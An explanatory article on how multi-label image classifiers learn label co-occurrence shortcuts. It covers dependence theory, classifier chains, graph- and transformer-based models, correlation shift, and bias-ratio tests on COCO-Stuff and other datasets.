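# Label Co-occurrence Shortcuts in Multi-Label Classifiers and Their Failure Outside the Training Distribution

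## Multi-label classification and labels that occur together

Multi-label classification is the machine-learning task of deciding which labels from a fixed list apply to an input. If a street photograph contains a car, a bicycle and a traffic light, a multi-label classifier should report all three and no absent objects. In single-label classification, the labels are mutually exclusive and the classifier picks one. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (Loza Mencía, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2018) traces the field to the sorting of text documents, from which it spread to music, proteins and scenes. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists disease diagnosis and autonomous driving among the uses for images. A label may name an object, such as "skis", or a property, such as "striped" or "smiling". Labels that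 name properties are also called attributes.

The input is x and the correct answer is a vector y = (y₁, …, yₘ), where yᵢ is 1 if label i is present and 0 if it is absent. With m labels there are 2ᵐ possible answers, or 1,024 for ten labels. Real data contain only a small fraction of these combinations. Loza Mencía and colleagues use a toy dataset of fourteen people's subscriptions to four kinds of magazine, in which only six of the sixteen possible combinations occur. For example, nobody subscribes to both a fashion magazine and a sports magazine.

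### One network, one output per label

A typical image classifier uses a single deep neural network to turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. In the standard design that *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) describes, the last layer computes one score per label, each a different weighted sum of the same features. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts each score s into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the label is present.

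Training compares that number with the correct answer t, which is 1 or 0, through the binary cross-entropy loss:

L = −( t log σ(s) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s)) )

If skis are in the picture and the network outputs 0.9 for "skis", the loss is about 0.11. If it outputs 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. Training adds up these losses over all labels and images and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. The annotations record which objects are present but not where they are, so the loss for a correct "skis" is equally low whether the network relied on the skis or the skier. The plain design has no component that explicitly models relations between labels, though some networks add one.

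Research on the subject often uses four kinds of image collection. COCO contains everyday photographs with labels for common objects. Its extension, COCO-Stuff, adds labels for materials and surroundings such as road and ceiling, bringing the total to 171. Singh and colleagues train on 82,783 of its images and test on 40,504. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, with labels for attributes such as hair colour and smiling. Chest X-ray collections pair each scan with its findings, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lungs. Pedestrian attribute sets contain camera images of people on foot, with labels for clothing, bags, sex and age group.

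### Measuring the answers

The user chooses a threshold to turn a probability into a yes or a no. For a given label, the true positive rate, or recall, is the share of images with the label that the classifier marks as having it. The false positive rate is the share of images without the label that the classifier marks as having it. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct.

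Suppose a classifier ranks five images by their score for "skis", and the two images that show skis come first and fourth. A threshold just below the second image gives a true positive rate of 1/2, a false positive rate of 1/3 and a precision of 1/2. These values depend on the threshold, so researchers often prefer measures that cover the whole ranking. One is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with the label outranks a randomly chosen image without it. Here that happens in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

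Average precision for a label is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the images that have the label. If there are two such images, ranked first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all labels. Zhu and colleagues call average precision and mAP the most common measures in the field. Unlike AUC, mAP depends on how common each label is.

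### Co-occurrence and two kinds of dependence

Two labels co-occur, in the statistical sense, when they appear in the same input more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Singh and colleagues report that 2,209 training images in COCO-Stuff show skis with a person and 29 show skis without one, so 98.7% of the ski images include a person. If the two labels were independent, people would appear in about 98.7% of all the images in the collection, but many show nobody. Attributes also co-occur, as in DeepFashion, a collection of clothing images where the "trapeze" cut often appears with "striped".

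A count of this kind describes the whole collection and does not show whether the two labels still depend on each other given a particular picture. *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes marginal from conditional dependence. Two labels are marginally independent if their joint probability over the whole dataset is the product of their separate probabilities, P(Y₁, Y₂) = P(Y₁)P(Y₂). They are conditionally independent given the input if the same holds for that input, P(Y₁, Y₂ | x) = P(Y₁ | x)P(Y₂ | x). Either kind of dependence can exist without the other.

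The first table follows from one of their examples, in the case where both labels share a rule. The rule gives "present" for half of the inputs, and noise flips each label independently with probability 0.1.

| Inputs | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gives "present" | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rule gives "absent" | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| All inputs | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

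In the first row, the probability of both labels is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9, so the labels are conditionally independent. Once the input is known, knowing one label doesn't help predict the other. Over all inputs, each label is present half the time, so both would occur together in 0.25 of cases if they were independent. They actually occur together in 0.41 of cases, so they are marginally dependent.

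The second table shows the opposite case, with a single input feature that is 0 or 1 equally often.

| Inputs | Both present | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two labels look unrelated over the whole dataset, but given the input x, each label determines the other, because they are equal when x is 0 and differ when x is 1.

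Skis and people resemble the first table more than the second. In a sharp photograph, each label can be judged directly from the image, and knowing that a person is present adds nothing once the skis are in plain view. The labels become conditionally dependent when the image leaves linked doubts about both, as with a distant dark shape on a slope that is either a skier, skis included, or a tree. According to Dembczyński and colleagues, labels are conditionally dependent exactly when the random deviations from each label's underlying rule depend on one another. They warn that correlated labels in training data are evidence of marginal dependence only. Marginal dependence also seems to be more common. Loza Mencía and colleagues cite 2013 work by Chekina and colleagues that found it more often than conditional dependence among pairs of labels in standard benchmark datasets.

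### When labels can be learned one at a time

The loss used to score a classifier determines whether it needs to model these dependencies. Hamming loss is the fraction of labels that the classifier gets wrong. Subset 0/1 loss is 0 if the entire vector is right and 1 if any label is wrong. Dembczyński and colleagues showed that a classifier can minimise Hamming loss one label at a time, by marking each label present when its probability given the input exceeds one half. To minimise subset 0/1 loss, the classifier must predict the most probable combination of labels, which cannot always be determined from the separate probabilities.

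This is because Hamming loss is an average with one term per label. Its expected value is therefore the average of the terms' expected values, each of which depends only on the probability of its own label. Subset 0/1 loss depends on whether the whole predicted vector is correct, so it can't be split into one term per label.

A blurred shape on a slope might be neither a person nor skis (probability 0.4), a person with skis (0.3) or a person without skis (0.3). "Person" then has a probability of 0.6 and "skis" 0.3, so the best answer under Hamming loss is "person, no skis", with an expected loss of 0.35 against 0.45 for "neither". Under subset 0/1 loss, "neither" is the better answer because it is wrong with probability 0.6, while "person, no skis" is wrong with probability 0.7.

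The best prediction for Hamming loss is also the best for subset 0/1 loss if the labels are conditionally independent given the input, or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least one half. Clear photographs meet both conditions. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that when neither condition holds, the classifier with the lowest Hamming loss can have a subset 0/1 loss almost 0.5 above the minimum. With m labels, where m is more than three, the classifier with the lowest subset 0/1 loss can have a Hamming loss that exceeds the minimum by close to (m − 2)/(m + 2), which is 0.67 for ten labels.

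Binary cross-entropy, like Hamming loss, is a sum of one term per label. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues, 2020) states the general rule that for any loss of this form, the separate probabilities of the labels are enough. The standard training objective therefore doesn't require the network to represent how labels go together, but it doesn't prevent this either. The network estimates the probability of skis given the whole picture, including the skier, so it can use the skier as evidence for skis even though the loss scores each label separately.

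The theorem also assumes full knowledge of the probabilities and a model flexible enough to express any rule. Dembczyński and colleagues note that with limited data, marginal dependence can help even under Hamming loss. If two labels follow nearly the same rule, pooling their examples makes the estimate of that rule more stable but adds some bias. In *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer*, Read (2022) observes that joint models still outperform independent ones in some settings where, in theory, they don't need to model dependence, and suspects causes other than label dependence. Better benchmark scores from a joint model are therefore weak evidence that the labels carry information about each other.

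### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Benchmarks usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so any pattern specific to the collection appears in both sets. In the paper's demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.

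The correlation in the data is separate from the shortcut in the model, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the correlation as the shortcut's origin. The imbalance between the 29 and 2,209 ski images makes the shortcut possible, but only a test of the trained classifier can show whether it learned it.

A classifier takes a co-occurrence shortcut when it predicts one label from another label's features. *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025) gives an example from COCO. The researchers removed the sink from a bathroom picture, and a classifier adapted from a pretrained network still reported a sink alongside the toilet. In another picture, a cow led to a false report of a person. These are selected cases, and the bathroom example does not isolate the toilet's effect, since the researchers also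 mention other contextual information.

The more familiar shortcuts rely on cues that normally have no label of their own. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia classifier that identified the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Researchers have to suspect such a cue before they can test for it. When the cue is itself a label, it is already in the annotations, so researchers can count how often it accompanies the target label and select test images without it. Training also directly encourages the network to learn good features for the cue, because the network is trained to recognise it too. Whether a shortcut uses a label or the background depends on the label list. COCO-Stuff labels roads, so a classifier that infers cars from roads takes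 a label-to-label shortcut there, but a background shortcut in a dataset without a road label.

### Correlation shift

A shortcut fails under correlation shift, which is a change between training and use in how often labels appear together, while each label looks the same. Suppose that of 1,000 training photographs of faces, 450 show both a smile and glasses, 50 show only a smile, 50 show only glasses and 450 show neither. A rule that reports glasses on every smiling face and on no others is right 900 times. If the classifier is then used on 1,000 faces with 250 in each group, each label still appears 500 times, but the rule is right only 500 times, which is no better than chance.

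Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, formally define correlation shift between a label Y and another attribute Z. The distribution of Z given Y may change, but the frequency of Y and the distribution of images for each combination of Y and Z stay fixed. In their example, a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA may fail on blond men if most men in the training images have dark hair. They treat Z as a nuisance attribute, so its overall frequency may also change. In a multi-label problem, the classifier must predict Z too, and isolating the change in co-occurrence means keeping both labels' frequencies fixed, as in the smiles and glasses example.

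The two fixed conditions rule out two other changes. If only 200 faces in 1,000 wore glasses, the frequency of one label would have changed, which *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists as label shift. If the new faces wore a style of glasses absent from training, the label's appearance would have changed. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) calls the arrival of unseen patterns diversity shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, draw similar distinctions with coloured shapes. Colour and shape may be correlated in training but not in testing, red shapes may be rare in training, or red may be missing from training. Training on blue hearts and red squares includes both red and hearts, so an unfamiliar colour or shape cannot explain why a classifier then fails on red hearts.

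Outside the laboratory, these changes usually occur together. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) points out that patient demographics are likely to differ between hospitals, and a second hospital may also have different scanners and rates of disease. The changes can also interact. In the 2023 experiments on combined shifts, which added coloured squares to images as a false cue, the models sometimes relied less on the squares when the test images were unfamiliar. A fall in accuracy at a new site therefore does not by itself measure how much a model relies on co-occurrence shortcuts.

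## How a classifier comes to predict one label from another

Researchers have long treated label co-occurrence as useful information, and several well-known classifiers are designed to use information about one label to predict another. A plain network has no built-in mechanism for this, but it can learn the same inference from its training images.

### Chains of classifiers

A classifier chain puts the labels in an order and gives each one its own classifier, which receives the input and all the earlier labels. These earlier labels come from the annotations during training and from the chain's own predictions in use. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) reviews the method and its variants. In a chain that runs from "person" to "skis", the classifier for skis would receive the picture and a 1 or a 0 for "person". Since 98.7% of the ski images in COCO-Stuff include a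 person, a 0 would make the classifier much less likely to predict skis, and a pair of skis leaning against a wall with nobody in the picture would be harder to recognise.

The design follows the product rule of probability:

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The chain rule holds exactly for any label order, so a chain can represent labels that remain dependent once the input is known. Finding the most probable combination of m labels can require checking all 2ᵐ combinations, so the original method predicts the labels one at a time, choosing the more probable value for each. In a three-label example from Read and colleagues, these choices lead to a combination with probability 0.268, although another has probability 0.288. An early mistake can also affect later predictions, because it becomes an input to the later classifiers. The label order also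 matters when the probabilities are estimates, and six labels can be ordered in 720 ways.

Classifier chains often beat separate classifiers even on Hamming loss, where in theory separate classifiers are enough. Read and colleagues explain this by treating the earlier labels as extra features. Suppose the inputs are two switches and the label is "exactly one switch is on". No threshold on a weighted sum of the two switches can compute this label. If an earlier label records "at least one switch is on", the sum 2 × (at least one) − (first) − (second) equals 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The earlier label adds no information beyond the switches, but it makes the computation easier. A more powerful classifier could compute the label from the switches alone, which is why strong base classifiers make much of the chain redundant.

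### A co-occurrence table inside the network

*Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ML-GCN, which mixes co-occurrence counts into the classifiers' weights. Each label is a point in a graph and starts as a word embedding, a list of 300 numbers that a model of written text uses to represent the label's name. The method then has four steps.

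1. Estimate. Count the training images that contain both labels i and j (Mᵢⱼ) and divide by the number that contain i (Nᵢ). The result, Pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / Nᵢ, estimates the probability of j given i.
2. Threshold. Set Aᵢⱼ = 1 if Pᵢⱼ is at least τ, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues use τ = 0.4.
3. Reweight. Give each label a weight of 1 − p on itself and divide p equally among its neighbours: A′ᵢᵢ = 1 − p, and A′ᵢⱼ = p Aᵢⱼ / Σₖ≠ᵢ Aᵢₖ for the others. The best value of p was 0.2.
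4. Propagate. Update all label representations together through Hˡ⁺¹ = h(Â Hˡ Wˡ), where Hˡ holds the representations at layer l, Â is a normalised version of A′, Wˡ holds learned weights and h is a simple nonlinear function.

In COCO-Stuff, P(person | skis) is 0.987, so "person" becomes a neighbour of "skis". The link is one-way because few pictures of people show skis. If "skis" had two neighbours, its updated representation would be 80% its own and 10% from each neighbour, before normalisation and the learned transformation. The threshold removes rare pairings that may be noise, and without it training did not converge. Chen and colleagues also warn that co-occurrence may differ between training and test images, so a table that fits the training set too closely can hurt performance. However, the threshold removes only weak links, so the 0.987 link stays.

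After two such layers, each label has 2,048 weights, and its score is the weighted sum of the image's 2,048 features. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the graph is no longer needed. They have the same form as the last layer of a plain classifier, and ordinary training could in principle reach the same values.

On COCO, ML-GCN had a mAP of 83.0, compared with 77.3 for the plain ResNet-101 network it builds on. Setting p = 0, which removes the neighbours and hence the co-occurrence table, lowered ML-GCN's mAP to 81.67, so the table accounts for only about 1.3 points of the 5.7-point gain. Image size may explain some of the rest, because *Counterfactual Reasoning for Multi-Label Image Classification via Patching-Based Training* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists the plain network with images 224 pixels wide and ML-GCN with images 448 pixels wide.

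A single co-occurrence table also hides differences between kinds of scene, since people appear with chairs and tables indoors but with cars and buildings outdoors. *Scene-Aware Label Graph Learning for Multi-Label Image Classification*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, describes a network that infers scene types without scene annotations, keeps a separate table for each type, and blends the tables to suit each image. The 2026 survey by Zhu and colleagues describes many later methods that compute label relations separately for each image. Both approaches are more specific than a single table, but the label relations they use still depend on training, so they can also be wrong when co-occurrence changes within a familiar kind of scene.

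### Training with some of the answers shown

Another method gives the network some of the correct labels and trains it to predict the rest. *General Multi-label Image Classification with Transformers* (Lanchantin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method with a model called C-Tran. C-Tran is a transformer, a network whose layers let every element of the input influence every other through learned weights. Its input consists of 324 vectors for regions of the image and one vector for each label. Each label's vector also encodes whether the label is present, absent or unknown.

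For each training image, label-mask training hides at least a quarter of the labels, chosen at random, and gives the network the true state of the rest. The cross-entropy loss is computed only on the hidden labels. When "skis" is hidden and "person" is shown, the network can lower its loss by learning how the two labels co-occur. In ordinary use the network receives only the image, but the label vectors still influence one another inside it. A user can also supply known labels. In an illustration from the C-Tran paper, the model gives "car" a probability of 0.42 in a rainy street. The probability rises to 0.86 after the user marks "rain coat" as present and "truck" as absent.

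Lanchantin and colleagues also trained a version without images, which shows how well labels can be predicted from other labels alone. The table gives mAP on the labels that remain unknown. COCO-80 uses the standard 80 object labels, COCO-1000 uses the 1,000 most frequent words in the captions of COCO images, and NEWS-500 uses the 500 most frequent nouns in the captions of BBC news pictures.

| Dataset | Neither image nor labels | Half the labels | Image | Image and half the labels |
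|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-80 | 3.6 | 21.7 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| COCO-1000 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| NEWS-500 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 18.1 | 35.5 |

A COCO image has about 2.9 of the 80 labels, so a random ranking would score about 2.9/80, or 3.6%, and the version given no information does score that. Giving the model half the labels raises the score to 21.7%, which confirms that the labels are informative about one another. When the model also has the image, the same labels add only half a point, as we would expect if most of the dependence between COCO objects is marginal and disappears once the picture is known. For news captions, half the labels predict the rest better than the image does, because the captions name people, places and events that the picture may not reveal.

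In ordinary use, label-mask training raised C-Tran's mAP on COCO-80 from 84.8 to 85.1. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so the gain does not show how well the learned relations would hold on images from other sources.

### The same inference without a built-in link

In a plain network, the inference arises from the rule by which training changes the weights. If the weight w connects a feature with value f to a label whose score is s, each training image changes w in proportion to

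(t − σ(s)) · f

where t is 1 if the label is present and 0 if it is absent. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the feature belongs to the label or to its companion.

Take the 1,000 faces from the earlier example, where smiles and glasses each appear on 500 faces and 450 faces show both. Suppose the output for "glasses" starts at 0.5 for every face, and one feature equals 1 on smiling faces and 0 on others. The average push on the weight from this feature to "glasses" is (0.5 × 450 − 0.5 × 50)/1,000 = 0.2. The push would be 0.25 for a feature that detects glasses perfectly. At the start, the weight on the smile feature therefore grows 80% as fast as the weight on a perfect glasses feature.

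Early in training, the glasses feature is probably imperfect. If it responds to 400 of the 500 faces with glasses and 100 of the 500 without, its push is only 0.15, and the weight on smiles grows faster. Later, the factor t − σ(s) approaches zero on every face the classifier already gets right, whichever feature it used. The 450 faces with both attributes then do little to improve the glasses feature, so most of any further improvement has to come from the 100 faces with only one of the two attributes.

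When one network predicts several labels, it can easily use features learned for one label to predict another. A network trained only to predict glasses learns a smile feature only to the extent that smiles help predict glasses, whereas in a shared network the "smile" label trains that feature directly. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) makes this argument for any network that learns several tasks together. The shared encoder must carry the features for every task, so features that matter only to one task can become false cues for another. In the paper's tests on synthetic images, the jointly trained model relied more on irrelevant pixels than a model trained on one task did.

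Zhu and colleagues describe a related effect that occurs when a classifier summarises the whole image in one list of features. If a picture shows a cat and a dog, both labels need a high score, so training moves the weights of both towards the same image features. Pictures of only a cat or only a dog favour weights that are far apart. In the survey's plots of COCO, a label's weights are shifted away from the centre of that label's images, towards images that combine several labels.

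### One shared network or one network per label

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of sharing a network between labels by training one network on all the COCO labels and a separate network for each label. They compared these networks on pairs of labels that often co-occur, such as "car" and "parking meter". Among images with both objects, the conditional true positive rate for "car" is the share in which the network reports a car. The conditional false positive rate is the share in which it reports a car among images with a parking meter but no car. On the pairs tested, both rates were higher for the shared network than for the separate networks.

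Xie and colleagues compare one network trained on all the labels with separate networks trained on one label each. They say this is the only difference between the two setups, and conclude that shared training captures co-occurrence even though the loss has no term for it. In their causal diagram, a separate network predicts a car from the car alone. But when the image also contains a parking meter, nothing in the network's design prevents it from using those pixels. If it starts from a network pretrained on a large photo collection, as their main models do, it already has features for many kinds of object. The experiment can therefore show that shared training increases reliance on co-occurring objects, but not that separate networks avoid it.

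A shared network also learns from 80 labels for each image, while a separate network learns from only one, and the average label is absent from about 96% of images. Separate networks may therefore learn poorer features or make fewer positive predictions. The threshold matters too, since lowering it raises both true and false positive rates. Xie and colleagues give no training settings, thresholds or numerical results for this comparison. The false positive rate in images without the companion object would help to explain the difference. If the shared network also falsely predicted cars more often in images without a parking meter, a general tendency towards positive predictions could explain much of it.

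### How far a companion can outweigh the picture

Even if sharing explains the whole difference, a higher conditional false positive rate does not prove that the network has learned badly. In the example of the 1,000 faces, smiles and glasses agree in 90% of the images, which is a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a face is plainly smiling, but the area around the eyes is blurred and the visual evidence is 5 to 1 against glasses. In other words, this blur is five times as likely on a face without glasses as on a face with them. If the smile does not change how glasses look, Bayes' rule multiplies the two sources of evidence:

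odds of glasses = (0.9 / 0.1) × (1/5) = 9 × 1/5 = 1.8

Odds of 1.8 correspond to a probability of 1.8/2.8, or 0.64, so the classifier reports glasses even though the visual evidence is against them. This is the right answer for the training data, where 64% of such faces have glasses. The next table shows how the correct probability changes with the agreement between the labels.

| Agreement between the labels | Odds of glasses given a smile | Visual evidence 5 to 1 against | Visual evidence 100 to 1 against |
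|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 9 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 50%, independent | 1 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

A classifier that keeps the training odds still outputs 0.64 after the labels become independent, when the correct value is 0.17. With a clear view and evidence of 100 to 1 against glasses, it outputs 0.08 instead of 0.01, and the yes-or-no answer is still correct. The training odds change the yes-or-no answer only when the visual evidence is weaker than 9 to 1. Correlation shift therefore affects blurred, small or partly hidden objects most. Regression with noisy continuous attributes behaves similarly.

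The effect on accuracy can be large. Suppose the visual evidence about glasses is always 5 to 1 and points the right way on five faces out of six. A classifier using only this evidence would be wrong on 16.7% of faces. Whether the person is smiling gives odds of 9 to 1, which always outweigh the visual evidence, so the best classifier for the training data reports glasses on every smiling face and on no others. Among smiling faces, this raises the true positive rate from 0.83 to 1 and the false positive rate from 0.17 to 1. This is the rule from the earlier example, whose error rate rises from 10% to 50% when the labels become independent, and to 90% if they agree in only 10% of cases. The classifier that ignores the smile would still be wrong on 16.7% of faces in both cases.

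A classifier can therefore have higher rates of both kinds of error, as in the COCO comparison, and still make fewer errors overall. Xie and colleagues describe the extra false positives as overfitting, but their test images come from the same collection as the training images. The same pattern would also appear if the shared network were correctly using how often the objects appear together in that collection.

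### Outdated statistics and over-reliance

The classifier in this example has learned its training data correctly, and its errors after the shift come from outdated statistics. If the user knows the new rate of agreement, and the attributes look the same as before, they can correct the output without retraining. For the blurred smiling face, the odds of 1.8 include a factor of 9 from the rate of agreement in training. Replacing the 9 with 1, the factor for the new rate, gives odds of 0.2 and the correct probability of 0.17.

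Over-reliance is a different fault, in which the classifier uses too little of the evidence it could have learned to extract from the image. Suppose the view is clear, and a good glasses detector would find evidence of 100 to 1 against glasses. The correct output under the training statistics is 0.08. A network with a crude glasses feature might extract evidence of only 5 to 1 from the same face and output 0.64, which is wrong even for the training population. Correcting the odds for a population where the labels are independent would still give 0.17, when the right value is 0.01.

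In the extreme case, the network uses only the smile and outputs 0.9 for every smiling face. The same correction turns each 0.9 into 0.5, because the output contains no information about the glasses themselves. A classifier that combined the smile with 5 to 1 evidence for or against glasses would output 0.98 for some smiling faces and 0.64 for others. It would give the same yes-or-no answers as the smile-only network, but it would still tend to rank faces with glasses above faces without them.

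Outdated co-occurrence statistics and over-reliance on co-occurrence can cause the same fall in accuracy after a correlation shift. Correcting outdated statistics requires new co-occurrence rates or a rule that leaves co-occurrence out, while correcting over-reliance requires better features for the attribute itself.

### Low error without the attribute's own evidence

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem about this kind of predictor. The paper studies models that first predict a set of attributes, called concepts, and then use them to reach a final answer. A model respects locality if it predicts each attribute only from the part of the input that determines it. For example, it would predict the colour of a bird's tail only from the tail.

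The theorem assumes that the model already predicts some attributes perfectly. These supply clues to another attribute j, of the form "if attribute i has value r, then j has value q". Suppose there are s clues. Each is right with probability at least 1 − α when it applies, and each applies to at least a share β of inputs. According to the theorem, some predictor of j that uses only the known attributes has an error of at most

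α + (1 − β)ˢ

The proof constructs a predictor that goes through the clues in order, follows the first one that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. A clue that applies is wrong with probability at most α. The probability that none applies is at most (1 − β)ˢ, and the proof assumes, as a worst case, that the answer is then always wrong. Adding α and (1 − β)ˢ gives the bound.

The term (1 − β)ˢ comes from multiplying the chances that each clue fails to apply, as if the known attributes were independent, but the theorem does not state this condition. The proof also assumes that each clue is as reliable when the earlier ones fail to apply as it is overall. Without such conditions, the bound can fail. Suppose ten known attributes are exact copies of one another, each present in half of the inputs. Attribute j is present whenever they are, and otherwise a coin toss decides it. Each copy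 gives a clue with α = 0 and β = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But the coin toss decides attribute j in half of the inputs, and the known attributes cannot be used to predict the toss, so no predictor based on them can have an error below 0.25.

The main point does not depend on the faulty bound. If two attributes agree in 90% of inputs, copying one of them predicts the other with an error of 10%. A predictor can therefore have a low error while ignoring the direct evidence for an attribute. This does not show that training will produce such a predictor. If glasses are clearly visible, a predictor that uses them can get an error below 10%, and training with cross-entropy favors that improvement. The theorem also covers only the original co-occurrence rates, so it does not limit the error after they change.

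Raman and colleagues covered parts of images and measured how much trained networks' predictions changed. They compared covering the region that determines an attribute with covering the region that determines an unrelated attribute. Their synthetic images show shapes at fixed positions, and each shape is a triangle or a square independently of the others. CUB contains bird photographs labelled with the colour and shape of body parts. The table gives the average change in predicted probability for their standard model.

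| Images | Attribute's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

When the attributes were independent, the model's predictions depended mostly on the right region. In the bird photographs, covering the wrong part had almost as much effect as covering the right one, and the model could still predict the colour of a tail that was covered. Reliance on correlated attributes would produce this result, though photographs differ from synthetic shapes in many other ways.

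A prediction may also depend on the wrong region for reasons other than co-occurrence. In a harsher test on the synthetic images, Raman and colleagues searched for the change outside an attribute's region that would move its prediction most. The prediction moved by an average of at least 0.4 for every network, and by more than 0.9 for those with seven layers, although these images contained no correlation to exploit.

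The result for birds doesn't establish over-reliance in every case either. Raman and colleagues note that some photographs don't show the tail, and a model can then predict its colour only from the rest of the bird.

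## How to test whether an attribute is recognised or inferred

How often two labels appear together is a poor guide to how strongly a trained classifier relies on the pairing. In COCO-Stuff's training images, people appear in 98.5% of skateboard pictures and 99.0% of baseball glove pictures, about the same share as for skis. Yet by the bias ratio described below, one standard classifier depended on the person about three times as strongly for skateboards as for skis, and almost 150 times as strongly for baseball gloves. Less frequent pairings can also mislead a classifier. In an example from *Correlative and Discriminative Label Grouping for Multi-Label Visual Prompt Tuning*, a classifier falsely reported a dog in a picture with a frisbee, although only 23% of COCO's frisbee pictures contain a dog.

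### The bias ratio

Singh and colleagues compare a classifier's output for a label when a companion is present and when it is absent. For a label b and a possible companion z, the bias ratio is

bias(b, z) = (average predicted probability of b in images with b and z) / (average predicted probability of b in images with b but without z)

Every image in the calculation contains b, so a perfect classifier would have a ratio of 1. If a classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.80 when a person is present and 0.35 when nobody is, the ratio is 2.3. This ratio, bias(skis, person), measures how much "skis" depends on people, and bias(person, skis) measures the reverse. For each label, Singh and colleagues consider the companions that appear in at least 20% of its images (10% in DeepFashion) and pick the one with the highest ratio. They call the 20 of these pairs with the highest ratios the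 dataset's biased pairs.

The list depends on the particular classifier. In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), Kim, Zhang and colleagues trained new classifiers of the same design and repeated the calculation. Their list matched the original on 18 of 20 labels for COCO-Stuff, 18 of 20 for Animals with Attributes (a collection of animal photographs), and only 10 of 20 for DeepFashion. They also corrected the count of ski images given earlier. The total is 2,209, of which 2,180 (still 98.7%) include a person.

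Of the 18 COCO-Stuff labels that stayed on the list, 13 kept the same companion. For skis, the new classifier had a ratio of 2.21 with people and 2.22 with snow, so snow replaced people as the companion. People and snow usually appear together in ski pictures, and the ratio cannot separate their effects.

Small samples also make the ratio unstable. For baseball gloves and people, the ratio was 339 in the original study and 31 in the repeat. COCO-Stuff has only 19 training images of a glove without a person, and both teams calculated the ratio on a fifth of the training data, which probably contained about four of those images. If the classifier had given one of the four a probability of 0.9, the average would have been at least 0.225 and the ratio at most about 4.4. For tennis rackets, which appear without a person in 24 training images, the ratio fell from 4.15 to 1.26 and the label was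 no longer on the list.

The ratio also misses two kinds of error. It uses only images that contain the label, so it cannot detect when a classifier reports a label that is absent. And because Singh and colleagues look for the highest ratio, they miss companions that make a classifier less likely to report a label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is less likely to report a tie when the image contains a cat.

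### Exclusive and co-occurring test sets

Singh and colleagues then test the classifier on each biased pair. For skis and people, the exclusive test set contains images of skis without a person, and the co-occurring test set contains images of skis with a person. Both sets also include all the test images without skis, because average precision needs images that lack the label. The next table gives the standard classifier's average results over the 20 biased pairs, along with the results from Kim and colleagues' replication on the same pairs. Top-3 recall is the share of images with an attribute in which that attribute gets one of the classifier's three highest scores.

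| Dataset | Measure | Exclusive | Co-occurring | Exclusive, repeat | Co-occurring, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff | mAP | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| DeepFashion | Top-3 recall | 4.9 | 17.8 | 7.0 | 22.8 |
| Animals with Attributes | mAP | 19.4 | 72.2 | 19.5 | 69.0 |

The gaps are large and the repeat confirms them, but part of the mAP gap arises because exclusive images are rare. For example, a classifier that recognises skis equally well with and without a person might, at some threshold, find 80% of the skis in both cases and falsely report skis in 0.1% of the other images. Its precision would still be lower for skis without a person, because there are fewer correct detections to set against the false ones.

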